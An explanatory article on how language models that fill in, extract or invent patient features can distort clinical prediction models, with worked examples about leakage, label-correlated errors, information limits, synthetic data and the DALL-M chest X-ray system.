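# Hallucinated Patient Features in Medical Prediction Models

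## How language models come to supply patient features

A hallucinated patient feature is an input that a language model produces for a medical prediction model and that is false of the patient or unsupported by the patient's record. The prediction model is often a regression or a set of decision trees that turns a row of data about one person into a probability. Researchers now use language models to fill in parts of that row. The errors are hard to see in a table because an invented heart rate looks just like a measured one.

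### Prediction models and their scores

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognostic model). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the field's reporting guideline, gives the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures as well-known examples. Each input is a feature, such as age, heart rate or "chest pain: yes". The diagnosis or outcome to predict is the label. Developers train the model on past patients whose labels they know, then test it on different patients. A feature whose definition or value came from a language model is a generated feature, and the prediction model that uses it is the downstream model.

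The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

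Other scores need a cut-off above which the model flags a patient. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients go to intensive care, and a model flags 150 patients, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 60/150 = 0.40, recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.48. F1 does not count the 810 patients whom the model correctly left unflagged. If the outcome is instead defined as staying out of intensive care, the same predictions have an F1 of 0.93. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria, and they advise against using it for models that support medical decisions. They do not extend this advice to tasks without well-defined true negatives, which arguably include extracting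 findings from free text.

A model that scores well on one dataset may score worse on another. One possible reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an early sepsis model from Epic, the medical records company. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. The two evaluations may have differed in more than their patients, so distribution shift may not explain the whole gap.

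Hospitals keep records to treat and bill patients, and researchers reuse them later. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* lists small samples and retrospective, repurposed and unrepresentative data among the field's standing problems. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also cites incomplete entries, misspellings and ambiguous abbreviations. A test result exists only if someone ordered the test. Other information relevant to a patient's prospects, such as habits and home life, is often recorded only in free text or not at all.

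A language model is therefore appealing, because it can read the free text and has learned a good deal of medicine. It could also make the prediction itself, but not always well. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that all of them had difficulty predicting length of stay. This is one reason to use the language model only to supply inputs to a conventional model, which then makes the prediction.

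### Four ways to fill a column

Mrs. Varga, an invented patient aged 71, arrives at an emergency department at 14:10 with chest pain. At 16:00, a downstream model has to estimate the probability that she will need intensive care within two days. Only information that exists by 16:00, the prediction time, may go into her row of input data.

**Extracting a finding from a note.** Suppose a triage nurse types "CP since a.m., denies SOB, puffed on stairs last wk", where CP is chest pain and SOB is shortness of breath. The developers want a column for shortness of breath, and the language model returns "yes". Anyone can check that value against the note. One reviewer may reject it because the patient denies the symptom today, and another may accept it because of the stairs, but both can read the sentence they disagree about. Nobody can tell from the note whether the nurse heard the patient correctly.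 Extraction is now an established use, and *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* is a systematic review that covers breast cancer pathology reports alone.

A language model can write code that computes a variable for every patient, using only the column names and without seeing any patient's record. For example, it might propose the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure and tends to rise as the circulation fails. Mrs. Varga's heart rate and systolic pressure are 88 and 132 at 14:20, 96 and 120 at 15:05, and 112 and 98 at 17:30. Code that takes the highest ratio before 16:00 gives 96/120 = 0.80, while code that omits the time limit gives 112/98 = 1.14. A reviewer can check either figure against the record, but can't tell from the record alone whether the ratio is useful for this prediction. An error in the code is also repeated in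 every row, and the tools that write such code seldom include safeguards against this. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems that automate parts of data analysis, including feature design, and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

**Imputing a missing value.** By 16:00, no doctor has ordered a test of Mrs. Varga's C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The language model fills in 6 mg/L based on the rest of her row. Her record has no measured value to compare this with. Developers can hide other patients' known results, have the model predict them, and measure the average error. But doctors order the test mostly when they suspect inflammation, so Mrs. Varga may not resemble the patients whose results were hidden.

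**Assigning an attribute nobody recorded.** The developers suspect that patients who skip their tablets do worse, so they ask a language model to score how reliably each patient takes medication, from 1 to 5. The model gives Mrs. Varga a 2, though nothing in her record bears on the question. The developers can't test the model by hiding known scores and having it predict them, because no patient in the dataset has one. They can ask again to see whether the score stays the same, or check whether it conflicts with the rest of her record, but a made-up score could pass both checks, so somebody would have to ask Mrs. Varga.

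### Unfaithful or untrue

Researchers use "hallucination" both for values that are unfaithful, meaning the source does not support them, and for values that are false of the patient. A value can have one fault without the other. If a nurse mistakenly records another patient's diabetes in Mrs. Varga's note, the extracted value "diabetes: yes" is faithful to the note but false. Her medication score of 2 is unfaithful, but it might be correct by chance.

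Published definitions of hallucination differ in what they compare the output with. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as outputs that look convincing but are factually incorrect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality.

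Faithfulness also depends on how much inference one allows. Kim and colleagues show a note in which a patient denies "edema", meaning swelling from excess fluid, and a summary in which she denies leg swelling. They count this as a hallucination, since edema can occur anywhere in the body. Plenty of clinicians would let it pass. A team at the company Augnito Research, in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), measured how much this choice matters. They had a language model judge the claims in machine-written notes against transcripts of 100 consultations. When the judge had to flag everything that the transcript did not state outright, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. When it could accept reasonable medical inference, and look terms up in a medical knowledge base, the figure fell to 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. (Similar averages do not prove that the judge and the humans objected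 to the same claims.)

The lenient rule suits a doctor's note better than a feature table. The Augnito team count "likely peptic ulcer" as supported when a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids. If that entry is used as a feature in a model that predicts ulcers, the feature is the language model's own guess at the label.

A third property is plausibility, which is easy to mistake for truth. A value is plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge and with the patient's other values. Suppose the language model generates a C-reactive protein of 6 with a confident explanation: the patient has no fever, stable blood pressure and pain that suggests a heart problem, so marked inflammation is unlikely. The number passes a range check, and a cardiologist might well accept the reasoning. A doctor then asks the laboratory to add the test to blood drawn at 15:10, and the result is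 84, which shows that the model's plausible value was wrong.

General quality checks do poorly against errors like that. Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in otherwise sound medical answers and scored both versions against the checklists of current medical benchmarks. The score often stayed the same, in one example even though the planted error was a hundredfold overdose. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in about 80% of reviews they judged the error serious enough to change diagnosis or management. The checklist items that worked named a specific fact. When the researchers removed those items in a separate test on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, the share of the hardest pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. All of these answers were free text, which gives a reviewer much more information to check than a single number in a table does.

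### Where fluent guesses come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Grammar and the names of capital cities recur often enough to learn, but a stranger's birthday may appear once or never and can't be inferred from a pattern. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

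Mrs. Varga's blood results presumably don't appear in any training text. A model can learn what these results tend to be in patients like her, but an estimate based on this can be badly wrong for her even if such estimates are good on average.

Later training could teach the model to leave such questions unanswered, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower the score. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p)L on average, which beats abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, the threshold is zero. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect.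 o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. A data pipeline that requires a number in every cell creates the same incentive to guess.

Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training on their ratings also teaches models this preference.

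Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be prevented. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, but the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods. Such a model is useless, however, and one that abstains only sometimes still loses some usefulness. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

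### False, spurious or too late

Generated features can have three kinds of faults. One is a false value, and the other two can occur even when every number in the table is correct.

One of these is a spurious definition, where the variable does not measure what its name promises. Suppose the language model writes code for "unstable blood pressure" that counts the readings. Mrs. Varga has two by 16:00, and both are real, but the count reflects how often nurses checked her blood pressure. It may predict well, since nurses check more often when they are worried. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. But the count becomes unreliable when the model moves to a ward where a machine takes a reading every five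 minutes, or when it has to work before anyone is worried. The early Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, after researchers excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. An updated version's AUROC fell only slightly in a similar test, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so not every model has this weakness. Comparing values with the record cannot expose a spurious definition, so somebody has to read the code to see what it counts.

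The remaining fault is a true value that was not available at prediction time. This is a form of leakage, in which a feature contains information that would not exist yet when the model has to predict, or that comes from the label itself. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) gives an example of each. Dialysis codes appear after the diagnosis, and doctors use serum creatinine to make it. Leakage inflates a model's test scores, but the gain disappears in practice because information from the future is not available.

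Even careful researchers can give a model information that would not be available at the time of prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An earlier version had received each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until discharge. The researchers removed it and replaced all their earlier results. They also excluded diagnosis codes, which staff typically assign at discharge and which have no timestamp in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Notes raise a subtler problem, since *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that they can reflect decisions before anyone carries them out.

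Mrs. Varga's shock index of 1.14 is a simple case of leakage, because it comes from a reading at 17:30. The leak in her C-reactive protein of 84 is harder to catch. Her blood was drawn at 15:10, so a filter on sample time would let the value through, but the result did not reach her record until 18:30.

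## What false data do to a prediction model

One invented heart rate among thousands of training rows does almost no harm to a prediction model. Thousands of false values may ruin the model or barely affect it, depending more on which patients have them than on how many there are.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a heart clinic has the records of 10,000 breathless patients, 20% of whom have swollen ankles. Of the patients with swelling, 40% turn out to have heart failure, compared with 10% of the rest, so the risk ratio is 4. Doctors mention swelling only in their notes, and a language model extracts it. The model marks 80% of the patients who have swollen ankles (a sensitivity of 0.8) and leaves 90% of the others unmarked (a specificity of 0.9). Within each group, its error rate is the same whether or not the patient has heart failure.

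The language model marks 1,600 of the 2,000 patients with swelling, and 640 of these have heart failure. It also wrongly marks 800 of the 8,000 patients without swelling, and 80 of these have heart failure. The 2,400 marked patients therefore include 720 cases, a risk of 30%. The 7,600 unmarked patients include the other 880 cases, a risk of 11.6%. The risk ratio falls from 4 to about 2.6 because a third of the marked patients do not have swelling.

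The ratio shrinks more when a sign is rare. If only 2% of patients had swollen ankles, the same sensitivity and specificity would reduce it to 1.4, because false marks would outnumber true ones by about six to one.

Epidemiologists know this effect well. Some studies of shingles and Alzheimer's disease use antiviral prescriptions to find patients who had shingles, but doctors also prescribe similar drugs for other herpesviruses. *The Association Between Herpes Zoster, Antiherpetic Therapies, and Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, warns that random misclassification can make a risk look smaller than it is or hide it.

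For prediction, though, the weaker ratio is the right one to use. Patients marked by this language model have a 30% risk, so a downstream model trained on the marks gives calibrated probabilities, although it separates patients less well than it would with error-free marks. If the clinic switches to a language model that makes no errors, 40% of marked patients have heart failure, but the downstream model still predicts 30%. The AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.679 despite this miscalibration, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. Developers who change the extraction step therefore need to refit the downstream model, even if the new extraction is more accurate.

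Statisticians can correct for the dilution if they have a sample with both true and extracted values. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) tested this on MIMIC-IV with simulated errors. A validation sample of 500 patients brought the estimates for a study of 5,000 closer to the truth. The correction helps researchers measure how strongly swelling is related to heart failure, but it helps a clinic much less with prediction, because the next patient's extracted value will be subject to the same kind of error.

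### Errors that follow the label

Suppose a second clinic wants to predict an underactive thyroid, which 16% of its patients have, and uses a language model to extract tiredness from the notes. In this clinic, 20% of patients are tired whether or not they have the disease, so tiredness is useless for the prediction. The language model again finds 80% of the tired patients. Among patients who aren't tired, it wrongly marks 10% of those with a healthy thyroid as tired, but 50% of those with the disease, because their notes mention a repeat thyroid test or a new prescription, from which it infers tiredness.

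It therefore marks 16% + 40% = 56% of the patients with the disease and 16% + 8% = 24% of those without it. The odds of being marked are 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 for patients with the disease and 0.24/0.76 = 0.32 for those without it, so the odds ratio is about 4, while the true odds ratio is 1.

| Feature | Marked, with disease | Marked, without disease | Odds ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen ankles, true values | 50% | 14% | 6.0 | 0.679 |
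| Swollen ankles, random errors | 45% | 20% | 3.3 | 0.625 |
| Tiredness, true values | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Tiredness, errors that follow the label | 56% | 24% | 4.0 | 0.660 |

The worthless feature now scores better than the extracted version of the useful one. Testing on held-out patients doesn't expose the problem, since their notes contain the same hints. Then the clinic starts using the model at first visits, before anyone has ordered a thyroid test. Without the hints, the language model marks 24% of both groups, and the AUROC is 0.5. The downstream model still predicts a risk of 31% for marked patients and 10% for the rest, although the true risk is 16% for both.

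Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a language model's errors will distort a prediction model. The language model is right about 88% of patients in the heart clinic and 83% in the thyroid clinic. If the thyroid disease affected only 2% of patients, the language model's accuracy there would be 87%, but the false odds ratio would still be 4. Developers therefore have to measure error rates separately for patients with and without the label. This is easy in the thyroid clinic. If a reviewer checks 50 patients with the disease and 50 without it, none of whom are tired, they should expect to find about 25 falsely marked as tired in one group and 5 in the other.

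Some real extraction errors look like this. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* used a language model to find patients who lived in care facilities. At the University of Maryland's hospitals, the model produced 21 false positives and only 2 false negatives. Three of the false positives came from a recommendation that the patient go to rehabilitation or assisted living in future, which would be a very strong hint if the label were "discharged to a care facility". Another three came from notes that described a need for help with daily activities but mentioned no facility. Most of the rest were less worrying, such as confusion with independent living for seniors.

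*Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* describes false positives in which language models recorded conditions that doctors had only mentioned hypothetically or listed as possible diagnoses. Doctors presumably list a disease more often for patients who turn out to have it, so these false positives should correlate with the label. The study also found that the models sometimes missed diabetes in patients whose notes mentioned only regular use of metformin, a diabetes drug.

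An audit for *Dementia-R1* (2026), a model that predicts the course of dementia, found a much lower error rate. A clinician checked 600 extracted scores of memory and daily functioning, and 589 were correct. The team judged the 11 errors to be random, with no consistent direction. An error rate below 2% can do far less damage than the rates in the two clinics. Still, 11 errors are too few for the most important comparison, between error rates in patients who declined and in patients who did not.

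Nor is it enough that the errors average out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a language model supplies the outcome instead of a feature, and a regression compares two groups of equal size, Z = 0 and Z = 1. The language model scores one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low, so its average error ε is zero. The estimated difference between the groups nevertheless shifts by

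Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ.

If a language model rates women's pain a quarter of a point too low and men's a quarter of a point too high, the study will find a half-point difference that does not exist. A different language model may have a different bias, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that the study's result then depends partly on which model the researchers chose.

Errors can also share a cause. Shaw (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, gives the example of a wrong date of diagnosis. Every feature meant to describe the patient's health at diagnosis then comes from the wrong day, and the time from diagnosis to outcome is wrong too. Generated code can easily cause such shared errors, because one mistake about the prediction time makes every column wrong.

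A coding mistake can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a test outside medicine, used data from a study that followed people over time. It compared regressions on variables that language models had prepared with the same regressions on correct data. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced every coefficient exactly. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, made a recoding error that changed the coefficient of economic activity on income from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Its scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed, so the researchers found the errors only by comparing its output with the correct data cell by cell.

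Correction is harder when errors are correlated with the label. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) simulated both kinds of error in older automated text classifiers. When the errors in a feature were systematic, only two of the correction methods recovered the true coefficient, and one of those was inefficient. All the methods need some hand-checked values.

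### The information limit

In both clinics, a doctor could at least have learned the truth by asking. A language model that fills in an unrecorded attribute has only the rest of the record to go on, which limits how much the new value can add to the prediction.

Let Y be the label, X everything recorded about the patient by prediction time, and Z a generated feature computed only from X. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, in bits. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

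I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Suppose a second woman has the same record as Mrs. Varga but never misses a tablet, while Mrs. Varga often does. The language model gives both women the same medication score or, if its answers vary at random, the same chance of each score. X doesn't include the difference in how they take their tablets, so Z can't contain any information about it.

Developers usually add Z to the columns they already have. The combined information is

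I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X),

and the last term is zero, because once X is known, Z has no further connection to Y. The generated column therefore tells an ideal predictor nothing new about the patient.

The results from the two clinics fit this account. Knowing whether a patient really has ankle swelling gives 0.065 bits of information about heart failure. The language model's marks for swelling give 0.030 bits, so random misreading destroys over half of the information. Knowing whether a patient is really tired gives no information about thyroid disease, but the model's marks for tiredness give 0.044 bits. That information comes from the thyroid tests and prescriptions in the notes, and a downstream model that read those directly would predict thyroid disease at least as well.

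In this limit, X is the whole record. If the downstream model has only a table and the language model also reads the notes, an extracted finding can add a great deal, because it brings in part of the record that the table left out. The limit also applies to DALL-M, which invents findings for chest X-ray patients, and FLAME, which infers a "social support" score for hospital patients.

This ceiling applies to every language model, however strong. A better model may decipher a note that its predecessor could not, or combine twenty laboratory results more effectively, and so come closer to the ceiling. Only adding data, such as Mrs. Varga's refill history from the pharmacy, can raise it.

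A feature can appear to break the limit if it draws on something besides X, for example through leakage or memorization. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) cites evidence that language models have memorized popular public tables. If a benchmark's patients were in the training text, a model could reproduce their outcomes, but it could not do this for future patients.

### Why such a feature can still help

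An ideal predictor would need unlimited training data, but real ones often learn from a few hundred patients. Mrs. Varga's shock index is her heart rate divided by her systolic blood pressure, so it adds no information to those two measurements. But a decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it needs many splits, and many patients, to approximate a rule about the ratio of two columns. If a developer supplies the ratio as its own column, the tree needs fewer of both. A language model that can identify useful ratios can therefore, in effect, substitute for additional training cases.

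Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version of this. They consider patients, or any other objects, in two equally common classes, each described by d measurements with normally distributed noise. A simple classifier averages the N training cases of each class and assigns a new case to the nearer average. When d is large, its error rate is close to

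Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. They then shrink the d measurements to a smaller number k in a way that keeps the difference between the classes and discards some of the noise. The same formula applies, with k in place of d. The shrunken data contain no new information, yet the error is lower for every finite N.

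With d = 2,000, k = 1,000 and S = 2.25, the error falls from 41% to 38% with 10 training cases per class, from 26% to 20% with 100, and from 7.1% to 6.9% with 10,000. Both versions approach 6.7%, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on these data. As training data increase, the benefit first grows, because a model with almost no data can't use even good features, and then shrinks toward zero.

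Developers can test for leakage by training the downstream model with and without the generated feature on, say, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the patients, and plotting the difference in performance. The gain should eventually shrink as patients are added if the feature is computed from data the model already has. It need not shrink if the feature leaks future information, because adding patients doesn't give that information to the model trained without the feature. *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026), which describes a system that writes feature code, reports the system's gain at these four sizes.

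The clearest clinical evidence comes from Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*. They used EHRSHOT, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks on the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. GPT-5 mini summarized each record, giving both the facts and their bearing on the risk. In one illustration, the facts are that a 72-year-old woman's sodium has fallen from 138 to 131 and that she started a diuretic 12 days ago. The interpretation is that diuretics of this type lower sodium most in the first week or two and that her risk is elevated. The researchers then made a second version that kept the facts but removed the interpretation.

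With 10 training cases per class, a downstream model had an average AUROC of 0.701 when it used the full summaries and 0.687 when it used summaries stripped of interpretation. With all the training data, the scores were 0.772 and 0.770. The benefit of including the interpretation fell from 0.014 to 0.002, as the limit predicts, although the confidence intervals overlap even with 10 cases per class.

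The full summaries also beat the unprocessed text of the record, and here the gain only narrowed, from 0.09 to 0.07. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to the best possible use of a record. The downstream model was a logistic regression on a fixed numerical encoding of a long, messy text, and it may never extract what the summary states plainly. None of the training sets had more than about 2,600 cases, either. A gain that does not shrink is therefore a reason to look for leakage, but not proof of it.

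In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same 15 tasks. They compared a language model's numerical encoding of the record with boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees, trained on simple counts of medical codes. With 8 training examples per class, the encoding was significantly better on 8 tasks and worse on none. With 64 per class, it was better on 1 and worse on 2, and with all the data, it was better on 2 and worse on 3.

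Two studies outside hospitals suggest how quickly the advantage can disappear. In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), written-out expert knowledge stopped helping language models after about 16 labelled examples. The AUROC of TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, kept rising with more examples, from 0.696 with 4 to 0.845 with 64. Ding pooled tests in which 126 students had two small OpenAI models from 2025 predict outcomes in 18 public tables directly, without training. When conventional models overtook the language models within the range of sizes tested, they typically needed about 6% of the available training data to do so. Conventional models would presumably need more data to overtake larger language models.

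### Nearly every patient invented

Synthetic data offer a way to test whether a prediction model can learn from a table in which almost every patient is fictitious. A model called a generator learns the patterns in a real table and produces a new table of patients who don't exist, usually so that hospitals can share data without exposing anyone. To test such a table, researchers usually train a downstream model on the invented patients, measure its AUROC on real patients whom neither the generator nor the downstream model has seen, and compare this with the AUROC after training on the real table.

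*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 health datasets, including Ontario births, hospital discharges in several US states and intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The team made 6,354 variants of these datasets by adding different sets of extra columns to the ones needed for the prediction. They then trained 7 kinds of generator, none of them a language model, on 10,000 records from each variant, for a total of 44,478 trained generators.

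The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, but the largest statistically significant effect on the downstream model was a loss of 0.0002 in AUROC for each percentage point of hallucination. At that rate, going from no hallucinated records to all hallucinated records would lower AUROC by 0.02.

Much of this surprising result comes from the definition. Pilgram and colleagues counted a synthetic record as hallucinated if it had no exact match in the full dataset that the training records came from. A woman with prostate cancer would count, but so would an ordinary patient who happened not to be in the dataset. A real patient from another hospital would usually count too. Thirty yes-or-no columns allow about a billion possible records, and the largest dataset had 4 million people, so most possible records are missing from it. The team knew this but chose the definition because any looser one needs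 an arbitrary threshold of similarity. They also found that the hallucination rate rises as tables become more complex.

A rate defined like this can be high when the data are good and low when they are worthless. Suppose a generator copies the heart clinic's patients perfectly but gives each a random home address. Every record is then a hallucination, but the link between swelling and heart failure is intact. Suppose another generator produces only the swelling and heart failure columns and fills both by tossing a coin. All four combinations exist among the real patients, so its hallucination rate is zero, but a model trained on its output can't learn the link. Pilgram and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the first case, that many mismatches are probably in columns unrelated to the outcome or in rare categories that hardly affect a prediction.

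The estimate of 0.02 also comes from a small part of the experiment. Testing whether AUROC falls as the hallucination rate rises requires rates that vary, and most were near 100%, so the team kept only the combinations of dataset and generator in which the rate had a reasonable spread. That left 8,766 of the 44,478 trained generators, or 19.7%. The counts add up only if these came from four of the twelve datasets, namely the Ontario births, the Texas discharges and two sets of COVID-19 data. For one kind of generator, the normalizing flow, the estimated loss was eight times as large, at 0.0016 per point. That estimate came from only 32 trained generators and was not significant, so it neither supports nor refutes the reassuring result.

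Training on synthetic data often made predictions much worse. On New York hospital discharges, boosted trees had a median AUROC of 0.806 after training on real patients and 0.651 after training on synthetic ones, a loss of half their margin over guessing. Their median loss was above 0.10 in seven of the twelve datasets. A small neural network lost less, falling from 0.859 to 0.832 in New York and by at most 0.034 in ten of the datasets. Pilgram and colleagues call the losses low in general, which fits the neural network better than the trees. The estimate of 0.02 came from four other datasets, so it doesn't conflict with the New York losses. Something in the New York synthetic data hurt the boosted trees, but the share of records without an exact match doesn't show what.

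The study shows that a downstream model can learn useful patterns from fictitious patients. This is reasonable, since the model needs the general relationship between features and label, which a fictitious patient can illustrate as well as a real one. The study also gives good reason to distrust any count of hallucinations that ignores which columns are wrong and how they relate to the label.

The evidence from synthetic patients is much less reassuring about invented features of real patients. The same generator produces a synthetic patient's label and the rest of the row, so the two can be consistent, and nobody needs a prediction for that patient. Mrs. Varga's label is real, and a false value in her row can change the prediction her doctors see. The generators had also learned from thousands of rows of the table they imitated, whereas a language model that invents a medication score has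 no true scores to learn from.

The largest difference is in the test data. Pilgram and colleagues tested every downstream model on real patients with their recorded values, so false patterns learned in training could show up as a lower AUROC. When a language model also fills in the test rows, the test no longer provides this safeguard. In the thyroid clinic, such a test gave the worthless feature an AUROC of 0.66. If the extracted values had been replaced with what patients actually reported, the AUROC would have been 0.5.

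## Invented findings for chest X-ray patients: DALL-M

*DALL-M* (Hsieh, Moreira and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that uses a language model to give patients findings that nobody recorded. The system expanded a table of 799 chest X-ray patients from 8 columns to 91 using GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that far stronger models have since replaced. The new columns include cough, smoking, a swollen neck vein and chest pain that eases when the patient bends forward. GPT-4 filled them in for both training and test patients.

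The team had good reason to want more columns, because radiologists interpret an X-ray with the patient's symptoms and history in mind, and this table held only age, sex and six vital signs. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old woman with an abnormal left lung, high blood pressure and a high temperature. They wanted to infer how likely she is to be short of breath or to be a smoker.

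### From reference articles to patient data

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, which covers more than 40,000 people. In the journal version of *DALL-M*, Hsieh, Moreira and colleagues (2025) report that only 799 cases had everything the study needed: an X-ray, age and sex, vital signs from emergency triage, and two kinds of label. Five radiologists produced the REFLACX labels by marking abnormalities on the images, and a program produced the CheXpert labels by searching the text of the original radiology reports.

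The downstream models had to predict five abnormalities, which the team calls lesions. They are atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), enlarged cardiac silhouette (a heart shadow that looks too big), pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural abnormality (anything wrong with the lining around the lungs).

DALL-M works in three phases. It first collects articles about each lesion from Wikipedia and Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and stores them in a searchable database. To answer a question, the system retrieves the relevant passages and GPT-4 writes an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

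In the second phase, GPT-4 answers seven questions about each lesion, covering symptoms, causes, clinical signs, laboratory results and personal history. The team wrote the questions after interviewing radiologists about what they want to know when they see a new case.

In the third phase, GPT-4 picks possible features from these answers and gives every patient a value for each one. Its prompt combines the textbook answers with the patient's radiology report, age and sex. This produced 70 new features, or 78 with the original 8. Radiologists who reviewed the list suggested 13 more, for a total of 91.

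A radiology report might well mention some of these features, such as a collapsed lung, but it would rarely mention most of the others. A doctor needs a stethoscope to hear a friction rub, an electrocardiogram to see electrical alternans and a breathing test to measure vital capacity. Somebody has to ask the patient whether the pain gets worse when they lie down.

In an example from the journal version, the retrieved articles link pleural effusion to swollen neck veins (jugular venous distension), decreased breath sounds and chest pain, so DALL-M adds a column for each. The patient is 65, with a temperature of 38.2 °C and an oxygen saturation of 92%. From these facts, DALL-M enters "yes" for jugular venous distension, "decreased" for breath sounds and "moderate" for chest pain.

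A doctor checks for jugular venous distension by looking at the patient's neck. It is a sign of raised pressure on the right side of the heart, often from heart failure, and age, temperature and oxygen saturation are of very little use in predicting it. If anything, the fever suggests pneumonia, which is also on the retrieved list of causes of effusion and doesn't usually distend the neck veins. The "yes" fits a typical patient whose effusion comes from heart failure, but this patient's neck veins may have been normal.

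### Worse than guessing the average

In one experiment, Hsieh and colleagues had nine language models estimate six vital signs from patients' radiology reports, then compared the estimates with the actual measurements. GPT-4 did best, with a mean squared error of 1.548 on normalized values, compared with 2.033 for random draws from a normal distribution. The team concluded that language models can produce values close to real clinical data.

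The random draws are a very weak opponent. If normalizing means scaling each vital sign to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then the mean squared error of any set of estimates is

MSE = 1 + s² − 2rs + b²,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates, r is their correlation with the true values, and b is their average error. Random draws have s = 1, r = 0 and b = 0, so they should score 2. Their actual score of 2.033 suggests that the team did scale the data this way.

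If every patient were given the average, the estimates wouldn't vary, so s would be 0 and the error would be 1. GPT-4 did worse than that on all six vital signs, with errors from 1.251 for systolic blood pressure to 1.966 for temperature. None of the nine models did better than the average on any vital sign, and the lowest error was GPT-3.5's 1.159 for breathing rate. Replacing all of GPT-4's estimates with the average would have cut its error by about 35%.

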